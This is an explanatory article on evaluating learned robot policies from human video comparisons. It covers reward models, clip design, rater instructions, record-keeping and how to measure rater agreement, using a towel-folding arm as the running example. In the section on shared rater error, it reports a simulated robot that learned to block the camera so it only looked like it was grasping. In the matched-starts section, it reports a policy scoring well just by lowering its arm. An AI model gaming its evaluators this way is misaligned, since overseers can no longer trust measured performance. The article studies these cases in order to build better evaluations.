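# Evaluating Learned Robot Policies Against Human Preferences Collected on Earlier Videos

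## What is being judged, and what old preferences can say about it

A robot policy is a learned program that turns a robot's observations, such as camera images and joint positions, into actions. Developers retrain policies repeatedly and need to know whether each new version behaves better than the last. People can provide evidence by watching pairs of videos of a robot at work and saying which behaviour is better. These recorded preferences remain available after the policies in the videos are no longer used, so developers may hope to use them to judge later policies too.

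Suppose the developers of a towel-folding robot arm trained a policy, P1, then a second one, P2, and collected 600 answers from raters comparing 20-second videos of the two. They have since retrained the arm and produced a third policy, P3, which no rater has watched. This example is invented, but the situation is common. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on a real arm that folds shorts. They collected preferences, learned a score from them, trained a policy on that score, recorded the new policy's attempts, and went back to the annotators for new preferences in every round. The towel developers want to know how well they can judge whether P3 is better without collecting new preferences.

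P1, P2 and P3 are checkpoints, which are versions of a policy saved during training. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. It starts with the towel lying on the table and ends with a finished fold, a failure or the end of the allotted time. A clip is the part of a rollout that a rater sees, and a comparison is a pair of clips and the rater's answer about which is better. A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to behaviour. Here the developers fit it so that its numbers agree with the raters' answers as closely as possible.

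The raters judged clips, but the developers want to evaluate a policy. A 20-second clip may show the arm flattening the cloth and stop before the last fold. A policy's performance also depends on the towels and their starting positions. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a method for ranking robot policies from videos, therefore defines a policy's quality relative to a "target evaluation distribution", meaning the tasks, starting arrangements and settings in which the policies run. The towel developers must decide whether to evaluate the policy on one hand towel laid flat in the laboratory or a heap of bath towels in someone's kitchen. P3 could be better on the first and worse on the second, and the 600 answers are direct evidence only about the towels that P1 and P2 handled.

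### Why ask people to compare videos

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the usual starting point. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so somebody has to write a reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg in terms of the robot's sensors, and that a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what people want. Demonstration is another option, but a person cannot easily demonstrate a movement for a body very unlike a human one. People can still recognise the behaviour they want. In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

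This argument needs some adjusting for towels, because people can demonstrate how to fold them. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on 972 recorded episodes of towel folding, 809 of them expert demonstrations that operators gave by steering the arms. Specifying a good fold is still hard. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) calls cloth folding "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and replaces a single success-or-failure verdict with points for each correct pick and place. Even a finer checklist leaves things out. Wang and colleagues show two rollouts that both end with the object in the basket. In one, the arm places it in a single smooth motion, and in the other, the arm misses its first grasp and has to try again. Both get the same success label, although a person watching the videos has a reason to prefer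 one.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, which is a reason to ask raters to choose between two clips instead of scoring each one. But a comparison carries less information than a score, and it can still be hard to give. Torne and colleagues describe a robot that serves toast. In one attempt it picks the toast up with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. An annotator who has to choose the better attempt overall must weigh hygiene against dropping food, and the answer does not record how they weighed the two.

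In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues also used two methods to evaluate agents trained on human preferences, and the difference matters a good deal for P3. When a task had a known reward function, they hid it from the agent, trained the agent on human answers, and measured how much of the hidden reward it collected. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 answers came close to matching ordinary training on the reward itself. The backflip had no known reward function, so they stated the goal in words, asked a person to judge how well the agent met it, and published the videos.

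The towel arm is in the same position as the backflip, since nobody has the true reward function for a well-folded towel. A reward model fitted to the 600 answers also gives every rollout a total, but that total is an estimate of what the raters liked. The 2017 experiments used the learned reward to train the agent, then judged the result by either the true reward or a person's assessment. Using a reward model as the final measure of P3 relies on it more heavily than those experiments did.

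### From comparisons to a score

The link between a score and a choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Christiano and colleagues apply it to clips. Let the reward model $\hat r$ give a number to each time step of a clip, based on the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ at that step. The score of clip A is the sum over its steps:

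$$R(A) = \sum_{t} \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A)$$

The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B is then

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose a clip of P2 has a summed score of 2 and a clip of P1 has a summed score of 1. The formula gives $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the P2 clip roughly three times in four. If the scores were equal, the prediction would be 0.5, and if the P2 clip scored 3 higher, it would be about 0.95.

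Nobody hands the developers these scores. They find them by adjusting $\hat r$, normally a neural network, until its predictions fit the recorded answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \left[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \succ A)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ records the rater's answer. If the rater chose A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0; for a tie, each is one half. In the worked case, a rater who picks the P2 clip, as predicted, adds $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss, while one who picks the P1 clip adds about 1.31. Wrong predictions add more to the loss when they are more confident. If the scores had differed by 5, the unexpected answer would have added about 5. Training lowers the total loss, which raises the scores of behaviour that raters chose and lowers the scores of behaviour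 that they passed over.

This is still current practice. Torne and colleagues use the same formula and loss on their real arm, with a separate score for each criterion annotators name, such as speed or alignment. They also let the score at each moment depend on everything the robot has observed so far, whereas the 2017 version for simulated robots used only the current step.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same answers as scores of 2 and 1. The scale has no natural zero and no threshold for "good enough". If the reward model gives P3's clips an average of 2.6 and P2's clips an average of 1.9 (invented averages), the developers have some evidence that raters would like P3 more, but no evidence that P3 folds towels acceptably, since raters can consistently prefer the better of two bad folds.

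Clip length matters for a related reason. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so comparisons between such clips cannot determine that constant. When a 20-second clip is compared with a 90-second rollout, the constant changes the longer video's total more because it is added at more steps. Developers who fitted their model to pairs of 20-second clips should therefore be wary of using total reward to compare whole rollouts of different lengths.

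### Three ways to judge P3

The developers can measure how often P3 completes the task, ask raters to compare P3 with P1 and P2, or score P3's rollouts with a reward model they fitted to the old comparisons. All three methods require somebody to run P3 and record what it does. In a real-robot test, an operator arranges the scene, watches the robot, resets the objects and notes the result. When Wang and colleagues added up this labour for six policies, the hours rose roughly in proportion to the number of trials. Reusing old preferences saves raters' time but does not reduce this labour.

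Wang and colleagues built a simulator to match their robot and its workspace, and trained a version of each policy for it. Success rates in the simulator differed from the real ones by 2.13 percentage points on average. The seven tasks involved balls, cups, plates and blocks, so it is unclear how well the approach would work with cloth.

**Measuring task success** requires a written criterion. Mao and colleagues have one for towels: the robot must take a single towel from a cluttered pile, fold it neatly and leave it fully inside a box within 120 seconds. Once the criterion exists, each rollout needs one verdict and no second video. The assumption is that the criterion captures what people care about, and a bare success rate seldom captures all of it. Mao and colleagues accordingly report two more measures, the number of episodes completed per hour and a score for how well the edges line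 up. Their three policies came out in the same order on all of them:

| Policy in Mao and colleagues | Success rate | Episodes per hour | Folding precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of all the recorded episodes | 62.1% | 18 | 2.2 |
| Imitation weighted by an earlier reward model | 78.5% | 24 | 2.7 |
| Imitation weighted by their own reward model | 99.4% | 32 | 3.6 |

Nothing guarantees such agreement. P3 might put more towels in the box than P2 but crease them worse. Success rates are also coarse when trials are few. Torne and colleagues ran 20 rollouts for each method on their real robot, which is normal for the field, so a single extra success moves the rate by five percentage points.

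**Asking raters again** means showing them P3 itself. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest example on real robots. Evaluators at seven universities ran two policies back to back without knowing which was which, matched the starting conditions within each pair, and then stated a preference. The project collected 612 comparisons of seven general-purpose policies, and about 100 were enough for a good ranking. The evaluators also scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for progress on the task. They regularly gave both policies the same score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved faster. This is direct evidence that preferences depend on more than task completion. Starting conditions are easier to match in simulation, and the evaluators in *RobotArena ∞* (2025) watch two videos that begin from identical conditions.

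New comparisons require rather few assumptions about P3, but the pairs have to be fair and the raters have to be people whose opinions should count. Their drawback is the human attention they require. Contractors in the 2017 experiments answered in three to five seconds, but their clips lasted only one or two seconds. Watching two 20-second towel clips in turn takes 40 seconds, so 600 such comparisons (the invented total) would take nearly seven hours of viewing. The developers would need some share of that viewing again for P3, P4, and so on. To match starting conditions, they must also either keep P2 in working order or lay out each towel as it lay in an old P2 video.

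**Scoring P3 with the reward model** is the only one of the three methods that relies wholly on old answers. Measuring success doesn't use them, and new comparisons can be made without them. Scoring with the model is also by far the easiest to repeat. Once the developers have fitted the model, scoring another thousand clips takes computer time but no raters, so they can do it for every checkpoint they save.

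Reusing the old preferences requires two strong assumptions. The features that separated good clips from bad ones in P1 and P2 must also separate them in P3, and the model must have learned those features rather than others that happened to occur alongside them. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and finds that, in general, the easier judgments are to collect in large numbers, the less one can learn about the task from a high score. Human verdicts are among the hardest to collect and come closest to measuring what the task was meant to achieve. Learned judges are easy to apply at scale, but their worth depends on how well they generalise beyond their training data. P3 lies outside that data because the developers retrained the arm to change its behaviour. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which presents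 a general reward model trained on more than a million robot and human recordings, notes that users often apply reward models to behaviour that differs substantially from the training data.

The developers also have to assume that raters would judge P3 by the same standards as its predecessors, and there is some evidence against this from shorts folding, a task very similar to towel folding. Torne and colleagues saw their annotators' criteria change as the shorts-folding policy improved. At first, annotators looked at whether each fold happened at all, but once folding was reliable, they looked at wrinkles and final alignment. If P1 and P2 mostly failed at the second fold, most of the 600 answers distinguish a folded towel from a heap. Hardly any would then help determine which of two finished towels has straighter edges, which may be the only difference between P3's results and the best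 of P2's.

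## Collecting comparisons that will still be usable later

The developers can avoid some of this trouble by planning for it before anyone watches a clip. They do not yet know how P3 will differ from P1 and P2, so they need answers they can use for more than the first reward model they fit.

The 2017 procedure of Christiano and colleagues is a useful baseline. After each pair of one- to two-second clips, contractors pressed an arrow key: left or right for the better clip, up for a tie, down for "can't tell". The procedure kept ties and discarded "can't tell" answers. A program chose the pairs, favouring those on which several reward models disagreed. The agent trained while answers were still coming in. In the experiments with Atari video games, the program fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 answers, so that fresh ones would carry enough weight as the agent's behaviour changed.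 The towel developers instead need answers that stay useful after the behaviour has changed.

### The question

Under the 2017 instructions, contractors had to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and judge only what they saw in it. They also had a specific rule for each robot. For the simulated robot Ant, they had to favour the robot that was more upright, and the faster one if both were equally upright. Ant learned better from people than from artificial answers computed from the task's true reward, apparently because of the rule about standing upright.

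For towels, "better things happen" is ambiguous. Suppose one clip opens on a towel with two of its three folds done, and the arm makes the third. Another opens on a heap, and the arm smooths it flat. More has been achieved by the end of the first clip, but the second arm may have done just as well with what it had. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separate the possible readings. Under "partial return", people compare the reward collected within each clip, which is what the formula in the previous section assumes. Under "regret", they compare how far each robot's actions fell short of the best ones available. Under "change in expected return", they compare how much each clip improved the prospects:

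$$\Delta = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at each step, and $V^*(s)$ is the reward that the best possible policy would still collect from state $s$. The values in this example are invented. Each completed fold is worth one point, and a perfect arm always completes all three. The first clip earns 1 point, starts with 1 point left to collect and ends with none, so $\Delta = 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. The second earns nothing and has 3 points left to collect at both its start and its end, so $\Delta = 0 + 3 - 3 = 0$. A rater who follows partial return should choose the first clip about 73% of the time, while one who follows change in expected return should have no preference. Regret gives the same result as change in expected return unless chance affects what an action leads to, such as when a towel slips despite a good grip.

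When raters compare complete rollouts from the same starting state, partial return and change in expected return imply the same preference, because no reward remains to be earned at the end and the starting values cancel. This is a good reason to show raters at least some complete rollouts.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried to get people to adopt a chosen reading. Showing them the calculated quantities worked, but this requires knowing the true reward. Training people also worked, but the effect disappeared when the same people had to apply the lesson in a new domain, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the question had a significant effect for some readings in some settings. So the developers can't rely on wording to determine what an answer means, but they should expect a change of wording to change some answers. They should also tell every group of raters the same thing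 about what the answers are for, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people altered their judgments when they believed that these would shape a learning system.

### What the rater sees

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in line with clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this held. Such short clips make sense when viewing time is the main constraint and the behaviour repeats quickly, as walking does, but they suit towel tasks less well. Torne and colleagues show complete attempts partly because two short segments may come from different stages of a task, which makes them hard to compare.

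However, complete attempts take longer to watch. In the time raters need for 600 pairs of 20-second clips, they could watch only 133 pairs of 90-second rollouts (invented lengths). Raters also agree less about long videos. *RoboGaze* (2026) had two annotators independently mark failures in 914 videos generated by robot world models, which are learned programs that produce footage of what a robot might do. Their agreement on whether a video contained a failure was 0.77 for videos of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for those over 80 seconds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators judged one generated video at a time, so these figures may not carry over to pairs of real videos. For the towel arm, a compromise seems reasonable, such as using clips cut at the same stage of the task for most pairs and complete rollouts for the rest.

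 In practice, that means starting both clips at the same event, such as the first grasp of a corner, and keeping them equally long.

Raters cannot judge what a video does not show. Christiano and colleagues removed penalties for large motor forces from their simulated tasks because a person watching a video cannot see force. *H2R-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generated robot videos, excludes clips that cannot be assessed reliably because an object is hidden or a contact is unclear. A gripper often hides the corner of the towel it is holding, so a second camera helps. The annotation tool in *Learning Primitive Embodied World Models* (2025) shows five synchronised views of a movement, but its users describe only one movement at a time. Raters comparing two clips would have to watch ten views at once. For towels, an overhead view and a side view are probably enough.

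The views should be the same for every checkpoint, and nothing in the picture should identify the policy. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score display in their Atari games so that the reward model could not read it. Timestamps and checkpoint names in a towel video should be hidden too. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) instead displayed each clip's total reward above it as a "soft reference" in a study with five volunteers. Answers collected that way may partly reflect the displayed number, which makes them a poor independent check on a reward model.

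Playback should run at normal speed by default, since fast playback hides hesitation and makes a slow arm look brisk. Raters may still need to pause and look closely. *RoboInter* (2026) gives its annotators frame-by-frame playback so they can find when a robot touches an object. If the towel raters have such a control, the developers should log its use.

### Matched or unmatched starts

The 2017 clips generally began from different states because the researchers did not assume they could reset the robot to any state they liked. They acknowledged that this made the answers harder to interpret, although training still worked. Different starting states are a serious weakness when comparing two policies, since P2 may look better only because its towels started out flatter. Atreya and colleagues had evaluators match the starting states by hand on real robots.

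The simulated alternative, *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), builds its scenes from real robot videos. From a video frame, the software works out the camera's position, turns the objects into three-dimensional models and fills in the background behind them. It also adjusts the simulated arm until its movements follow the recorded ones. Raters compare each matched pair of videos double-blind. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, supplied 8,749 comparisons across 70 scenes. To qualify, they had to answer at least eight pairs correctly on a ten-pair quiz.

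There is little evidence that these scenes predict real performance. Jangir and colleagues tested one task, putting a carrot on a plate, in simulation and in the real world. Two policies succeeded in both and a third failed in both. They also acknowledge that simulators handle fine contact badly, which makes simulation less promising for cloth. Using too few starting arrangements can also make scores misleading. In one group of their scenes, a policy called Octo earned a high automatic score by slowly lowering its arm, because the target object happened to be in the way.

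Matched starts have a less obvious cost for the reward model. Suppose its score for a clip is the sum of a part that depends only on the starting state, $g(s_0)$, and a part that depends on what the arm then does, $h$. For two clips with the same start,

$$R(A) - R(B) = [g(s_0) + h(A)] - [g(s_0) + h(B)] = h(A) - h(B)$$

The answers therefore place no constraint on $g$. The model could give every bath towel two extra points and fit the data equally well. If P3 later folds a larger share of bath towels than P2 did, those points will raise its average even if it folds no better. The developers should use matching starts in most pairs, include some pairs with different starts so that the answers also compare different towels, and score P3 on the same mix of towels as P2.

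### The answers

A tie and a "can't tell" mean different things. If two folds are equally straight, their scores should be close, but if the gripper hides both folds, the answer shows only that the camera was badly placed. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not too common. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* were told to avoid ties so that each of 400 queries would yield a decision. This gives the model more decisions to learn from, but some will be nearly random, and nobody can identify those afterwards.

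Ties can change a win rate considerably. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) tests HOCALT, a method for turning videos of people into robot movements. Participants compared its clips with clips of a robot under human remote control, on a scale from −100 (strongly prefer the left clip) to 100 (strongly prefer the right), with 0 for no preference. HOCALT's win rate was 69.68% with ties in the total and 80.4% without them, which implies that about 13% of the answers were ties. A developer who had stored only the decisive answers could not calculate the first figure. *RobotArena ∞* avoids this problem by recording ties, even though its ranking leaves them out. "Can't tell" answers should be kept too. *RobotAPO* (2026), which collects preferences about generated robot videos, keeps "uncertain" labels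 for later audits although it does not train on them.

A single overall answer is quick to give but, as in the toast example, it hides how the rater weighed the criteria. The 2017 instructions for Ant settled this in advance by ranking the criteria, which makes answers more consistent but means they reflect the developers' priorities instead of the raters'. Participants in the HOCALT study had three criteria in mind but answered on one scale, so nobody can now separate the criteria. Torne and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting separate answers.

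*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs the rater's attention to particular features in each query. Its version of the Bradley–Terry model weights each feature of behaviour by how much the rater attended to it on that query. A weight of zero removes the feature from the calculation, so an answer about edges would leave the estimated value of speed unchanged, but this works only if the rater ignored speed. For the towels, collecting an overall answer plus separate answers on edges, wrinkles and speed would take a few more seconds per pair. If crooked edges matter more by the time P3 arrives, the developers can then go back to the answers about edges.

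They could also ask for a written reason. *RobotArena ∞* reports that requiring one "led to more accurate human annotations", but offers no measurement to support this. It gives no error rates, includes no group of raters who wrote nothing, and does not define accuracy. It is also unclear whether the claim concerns the explanation of the choice described in the main text or the interface described in the appendix, where raters wrote what each robot did before choosing. A proper test would assign raters at random to write or not to write, then compare their errors on pairs with known answers. The effect is plausible, and written reasons are useful even without it because a comment such as "left edge crooked" will still be informative when P3 is ready.

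### Which pairs to show

Always pairing a P1 clip with a P2 clip is the simplest plan, but if P2 usually wins and the laboratory lights changed between the two recordings, a reward model can fit most of the answers by recognising the lighting. Pairing clips from the same checkpoint prevents this, because both clips share the lighting and only the folding differs. Mixing towels within each checkpoint's clips similarly avoids confusing the policy with the task.

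The comparisons should also include failed attempts. The HOCALT study used only successful ones, which suits a question about the quality of demonstrations, but a reward model fitted to such clips would have no examples of a dropped towel. A lack of pairs in which both towels are finished is just as damaging if P3 is good, because only those pairs directly train the model to tell a neat fold from a passable one. The developers should seek them out even if P1 and P2 rarely finish.

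A program can also choose pairs by how much their answers are likely to improve the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as a sequential experiment in which each comparison should help as much as possible within a limited budget. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models to different samples of the answers, drew ten candidate pairs for every one they showed, and chose those on which the models disagreed most. A pair where the models gave clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning would be chosen ahead of one where they gave it 80%, 80% and 70%. The researchers called the method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than random choice. One possible reason is that models also disagree about confusing clips, and people can tell little from those clips either.

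Later results are mixed too. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), simulated experiments needed about 958 random queries to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%. Choosing queries by mutual information, which is how much the answer should reveal about the reward, took 563, and a method called Boundary Lookahead took 413. At two minutes per query, Boundary Lookahead would save 18.2 hours over random choice. But as the number of outcomes that mattered grew, mutual information lost its advantage and eventually needed more queries than random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection at equal budgets for language models and finds that random selection is hard to beat. Towel folding has many features that might matter, so the developers should not assume a large saving.

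The developers need random pairs for testing, whatever they decide about training. In an invented example, a program selects 400 of the 600 pairs, and the developers draw the other 200 at random from all the available clips. A reward model fitted without these answers correctly predicts 60% of the answers on the selected pairs and 80% on the random ones. The pooled accuracy of 67% doesn't describe any relevant population of clips, because it depends on how many hard pairs the program happened to pick. The 80% estimates accuracy on ordinary pairs of P1 and P2 clips, with a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way if the answers are independent. If the program always took the pairs with the most disagreement, reweighting the selected pairs could not produce such an estimate, because the other pairs had no chance of being selected. The developers should draw the random pairs first and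 keep them out of training.

### The record to store

*RobotAPO* saves each generated video with its prompt, visual conditions, checkpoint identifier, random seed and file path before anyone judges it. Rollouts on a physical robot need a fuller record, because nobody can regenerate them from a seed.

| Item | What to keep | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full videos | Every camera's view of the whole rollout, the robot's observations and actions, and the times at which each clip starts and ends | Cutting longer clips, showing the old behaviour to new raters, or fitting a reward model that needs other inputs |
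| Checkpoint | The saved policy, its control software and the robot's settings | Running P2 beside P3 on new towels |
| Starting state | A photograph, the towel's identity and its position | Giving P3 the same start, or separating a better policy from an easier towel |
| Instruction wording | The exact question, guidance, examples and answer options | Repeating the question, or telling a change of wording from a change of opinion |
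| Rater | A code that stands for the person | Checking whether a few people dominate the data, or asking the same person again |
| Date | When the robot ran and when the rater answered | Tracing a shift in standards, or linking odd answers to a change in the laboratory |
| Presentation order | Which clip was on the left or came first, and the pair's place in the session | Detecting a habit of choosing one side, or the effects of fatigue |
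| Reason for selection | Random draw or program's choice, with the program's version | Recovering a fair test set |

Losing a policy's checkpoint is less serious than losing the wording of the question or the full videos. If P2's checkpoint is lost but its videos and starting states survive, the developers can lay out the same towels for P3 and ask raters to compare the new videos with the old ones. They can also show raters some of the old pairs again, as anchor clips, to put both rounds on one scale. But if the question's original wording is lost, a different answer to an anchor pair could come from the new wording as easily as from a change in the raters' standards. And if the developers kept only the 20-second clips, later raters can't tell whether the towel was still folded at the end of the run.

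## Measuring how reliable the answers are

Some of the 600 answers will be wrong even if the developers store them carefully. A rater may press the wrong key or choose the worse fold because the camera made it look better. The developers will use the answers to fit a reward model and to test it, so they need to know how common each kind of mistake is.

### Random and shared error

Random errors are slips that raters make independently of one another, and collecting more answers reduces their effect. Suppose each of three raters picks the wrong clip 10% of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same pair, which happens with probability

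$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

A majority vote therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and further raters would reduce it more.

Adding more raters doesn't reduce errors that they all make for the same reason. A well-known example appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Because training rewarded whatever the raters approved of, the robot learned to do this. The view could have fooled even careful raters, since a flat image gives few clues to depth. Showing it to another hundred people would probably have produced another hundred wrong answers. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

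Other shared errors involve quantities that no camera records, such as force and torque (the turning force at a joint). An arm can pull a towel hard enough to stretch its hem while moving gently. Wang and colleagues told their raters to use only the videos, but one of the four criteria was "Force / Effort Control". Raters can judge this by how abrupt the motion looks, and they may well agree, but their agreement is weak evidence of how hard the motors worked. If the towel developers care about force, they should read it from the arm's sensors.

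### Five checks

The developers can measure a good deal of this by spending part of the rating budget on checks.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Show some pairs to the same rater again | Slips and unsteady judgment | Mistakes the rater makes both times |
| Show some pairs to another rater | Slips, and differences in what raters value | Mistakes both raters make |
| Swap left and right on half of the repeats | A habit of choosing one side | Errors unrelated to position |
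| Include pairs with a known answer | Inattention, misunderstood instructions and some shared errors | Errors on close pairs, if the known ones are all easy |
| Ask one rater about all three pairs among clips A, B and C | Answers that no single score can fit | A consistent ranking based on the wrong thing |

Repeated pairs need to be shown both in their original order and with the videos swapped. A rater who always presses the left key will choose the same video again when the order is unchanged, but the other video when it is swapped. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of each pair, which stops this habit from systematically favouring one policy but does not measure it. Some time should also pass between repeats so that people don't just remember their first answer. In the HOCALT study, no participant saw the same clip twice, so its data cannot be used to measure how consistent each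 person was.

Known-answer pairs are useful because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The Bradley–Terry model makes such mistakes very unlikely. If two clips' scores differ by 5, it gives the worse clip a 0.7% chance of being chosen. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are wrong, so the assumed error rate never falls below 5%, and in this example the worse clip's chance rises to about 5.6%. The towel developers can measure their own raters' error rate instead of assuming it, by including pairs in which one arm folds the towel and the other drops it on the floor.

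Easy pairs of this kind won't reveal a grasp that only looks successful on video, because the known answer must come from something other than the video. After each rollout, an operator could lift the towel, check for hidden creases and measure how far apart the edges are. The developers could then include some pairs in which the fold that looks better on camera is worse. If nearly everyone gets those wrong, the problem is the camera view, and removing raters would not fix it. The developers should also not treat their own taste as a known answer. Dropping raters who prefer a fast fold to a neat one would raise the measured agreement by removing a genuine difference of opinion.

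A cycle occurs when a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. A few cycles are no cause for alarm, though. Suppose the rater really ranks the clips A, B, C and gets each answer wrong independently with probability $e$. A cycle appears if only the A–C answer is wrong, or if both of the others are wrong and A–C is right:

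$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

With $e = 0.1$, slips alone would make 9% of the triples cyclic, and pure guessing would make 25% cyclic. If the developers find 20% in raters who otherwise slip only 10% of the time, a likely explanation is that they are switching criteria, such as choosing on speed for one pair and on edges for the next. All three answers must come from the same person, because pooled answers can form a cycle even when nobody's own answers do. For example, if three raters rank the clips ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A in turn.

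### What 82% agreement implies

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs and agree on 82 of them (invented numbers). If each errs independently with probability $e$, and is equally likely to err on any pair, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.82$$

This gives $e = 0.1$. The equation has another solution, $e = 0.9$, in which each rater is wrong 90% of the time. Agreement alone can't rule that out, so the developers have to assume that raters do better than chance.

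An error rate of 10% limits how well any reward model can appear to perform. A perfect one would match a single rater's answers only 90% of the time, since the other 10% are mistakes. Now take a model that matches 80%. Let $q$ be the share of pairs on which it is actually right. It matches the rater when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.8$$

and $q = 0.875$. The model is right about 87.5% of the time, which is better than its raw score suggests. This correction matters because Wan and colleagues identify agreement with human labels as one of the three main ways in which researchers validate automatic judges of robot behaviour.

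The result is much less certain than it looks. With only 100 repeated pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74.5% to 89.5%. At the low end, the raters' error rate would be 15% and the model would be right on 93% of pairs, while at the high end those figures would be 6% and 84%. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the 80% figure.

Errors are also unlikely to be equally common on every pair. Suppose 64 of the 100 pairs are so clear that nobody gets them wrong, and the other 36 are so close that people effectively choose at random. Two raters will agree on all 64 clear pairs and, on average, on half of the close ones, which again makes 82. But a perfect reward model would match a single rater on only 82% of pairs, instead of 90%. Closeness seems to matter in practice. In *HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of generated videos of hands, automatic scores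 matched people's choices on 88.9% of pairs whose scores differed by more than the median gap, and on 73.7% of the rest. The towel developers should report agreement separately for obvious pairs and for pairs of finished towels.

Shared errors do more damage. Suppose that on 10 of the 100 pairs, the camera hides a bad crease and the worse towel looks better to everyone. Relative to what they see, the raters still slip 10% of the time, so they still agree on 82 pairs. But the chance that a rater picks the towel that really is better falls to

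$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Each rater is now wrong 18% of the time, but the agreement figure has not changed. A reward model that always picked the better towel would match 82% of the raters' answers, while one that had fully learned the illusion would match 90% and appear to be the better model.

The estimate of 87.5% is now the share of pairs on which the model picks the towel that *looks* better. If it gets all 10 pairs with a misleading camera view wrong, it is right on 77.5% of the total, and if it gets them all right, on 97.5%. The developers can't tell from the answers where in this range the model lies, so they need the measurements of the actual towels. The lower end seems more likely, since the model was fitted to the same raters' choices.

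Asking the same rater to repeat comparisons helps explain the remaining disagreements. If each person gives the same answer on 94% of their own repeats (also invented), a slip rate of about 3% is enough to explain the inconsistency. Two such people with the same standards should also agree with each other about 94% of the time. Since they agree on only 82%, most of their disagreement probably comes from valuing or noticing different things. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences about robot actions, similarly treats differences between participants as preferences and measures noise by asking the same participant again. Its participants chose actions for a described scene instead of comparing videos of policies, but the method should carry over.

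### How often real raters agree

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure agreement among people comparing videos of robot policies. The most useful figures come from Wang and colleagues, who showed the same three people 200 pairs of videos in each of two simulated settings, without identifying the policies. All three chose the same video on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other, compared with the 25% expected if they had guessed.

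These figures need to be converted before they can be compared with the 82% in the towel example. When three people choose between two videos and are not unanimous, one of the three pairs of raters agrees. Average agreement between two raters is therefore 78.5% plus a third of the remaining 21.5%, or 85.7%, and 86.7% in the other setting. If errors were independent and equally likely on every video pair, each rater would err 7 to 8% of the time. However, about a third of the video pairs compare a successful attempt with a failed one, and those are presumably the easiest to judge, so agreement about two neatly folded towels could easily be lower.

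There is more evidence on ratings, where people score one video at a time. In *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated 800 videos of simulated robot tasks from 1 to 5, and the correlation for a single rater was 0.821. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over $k$ raters from the single-rater correlation $r_1$:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

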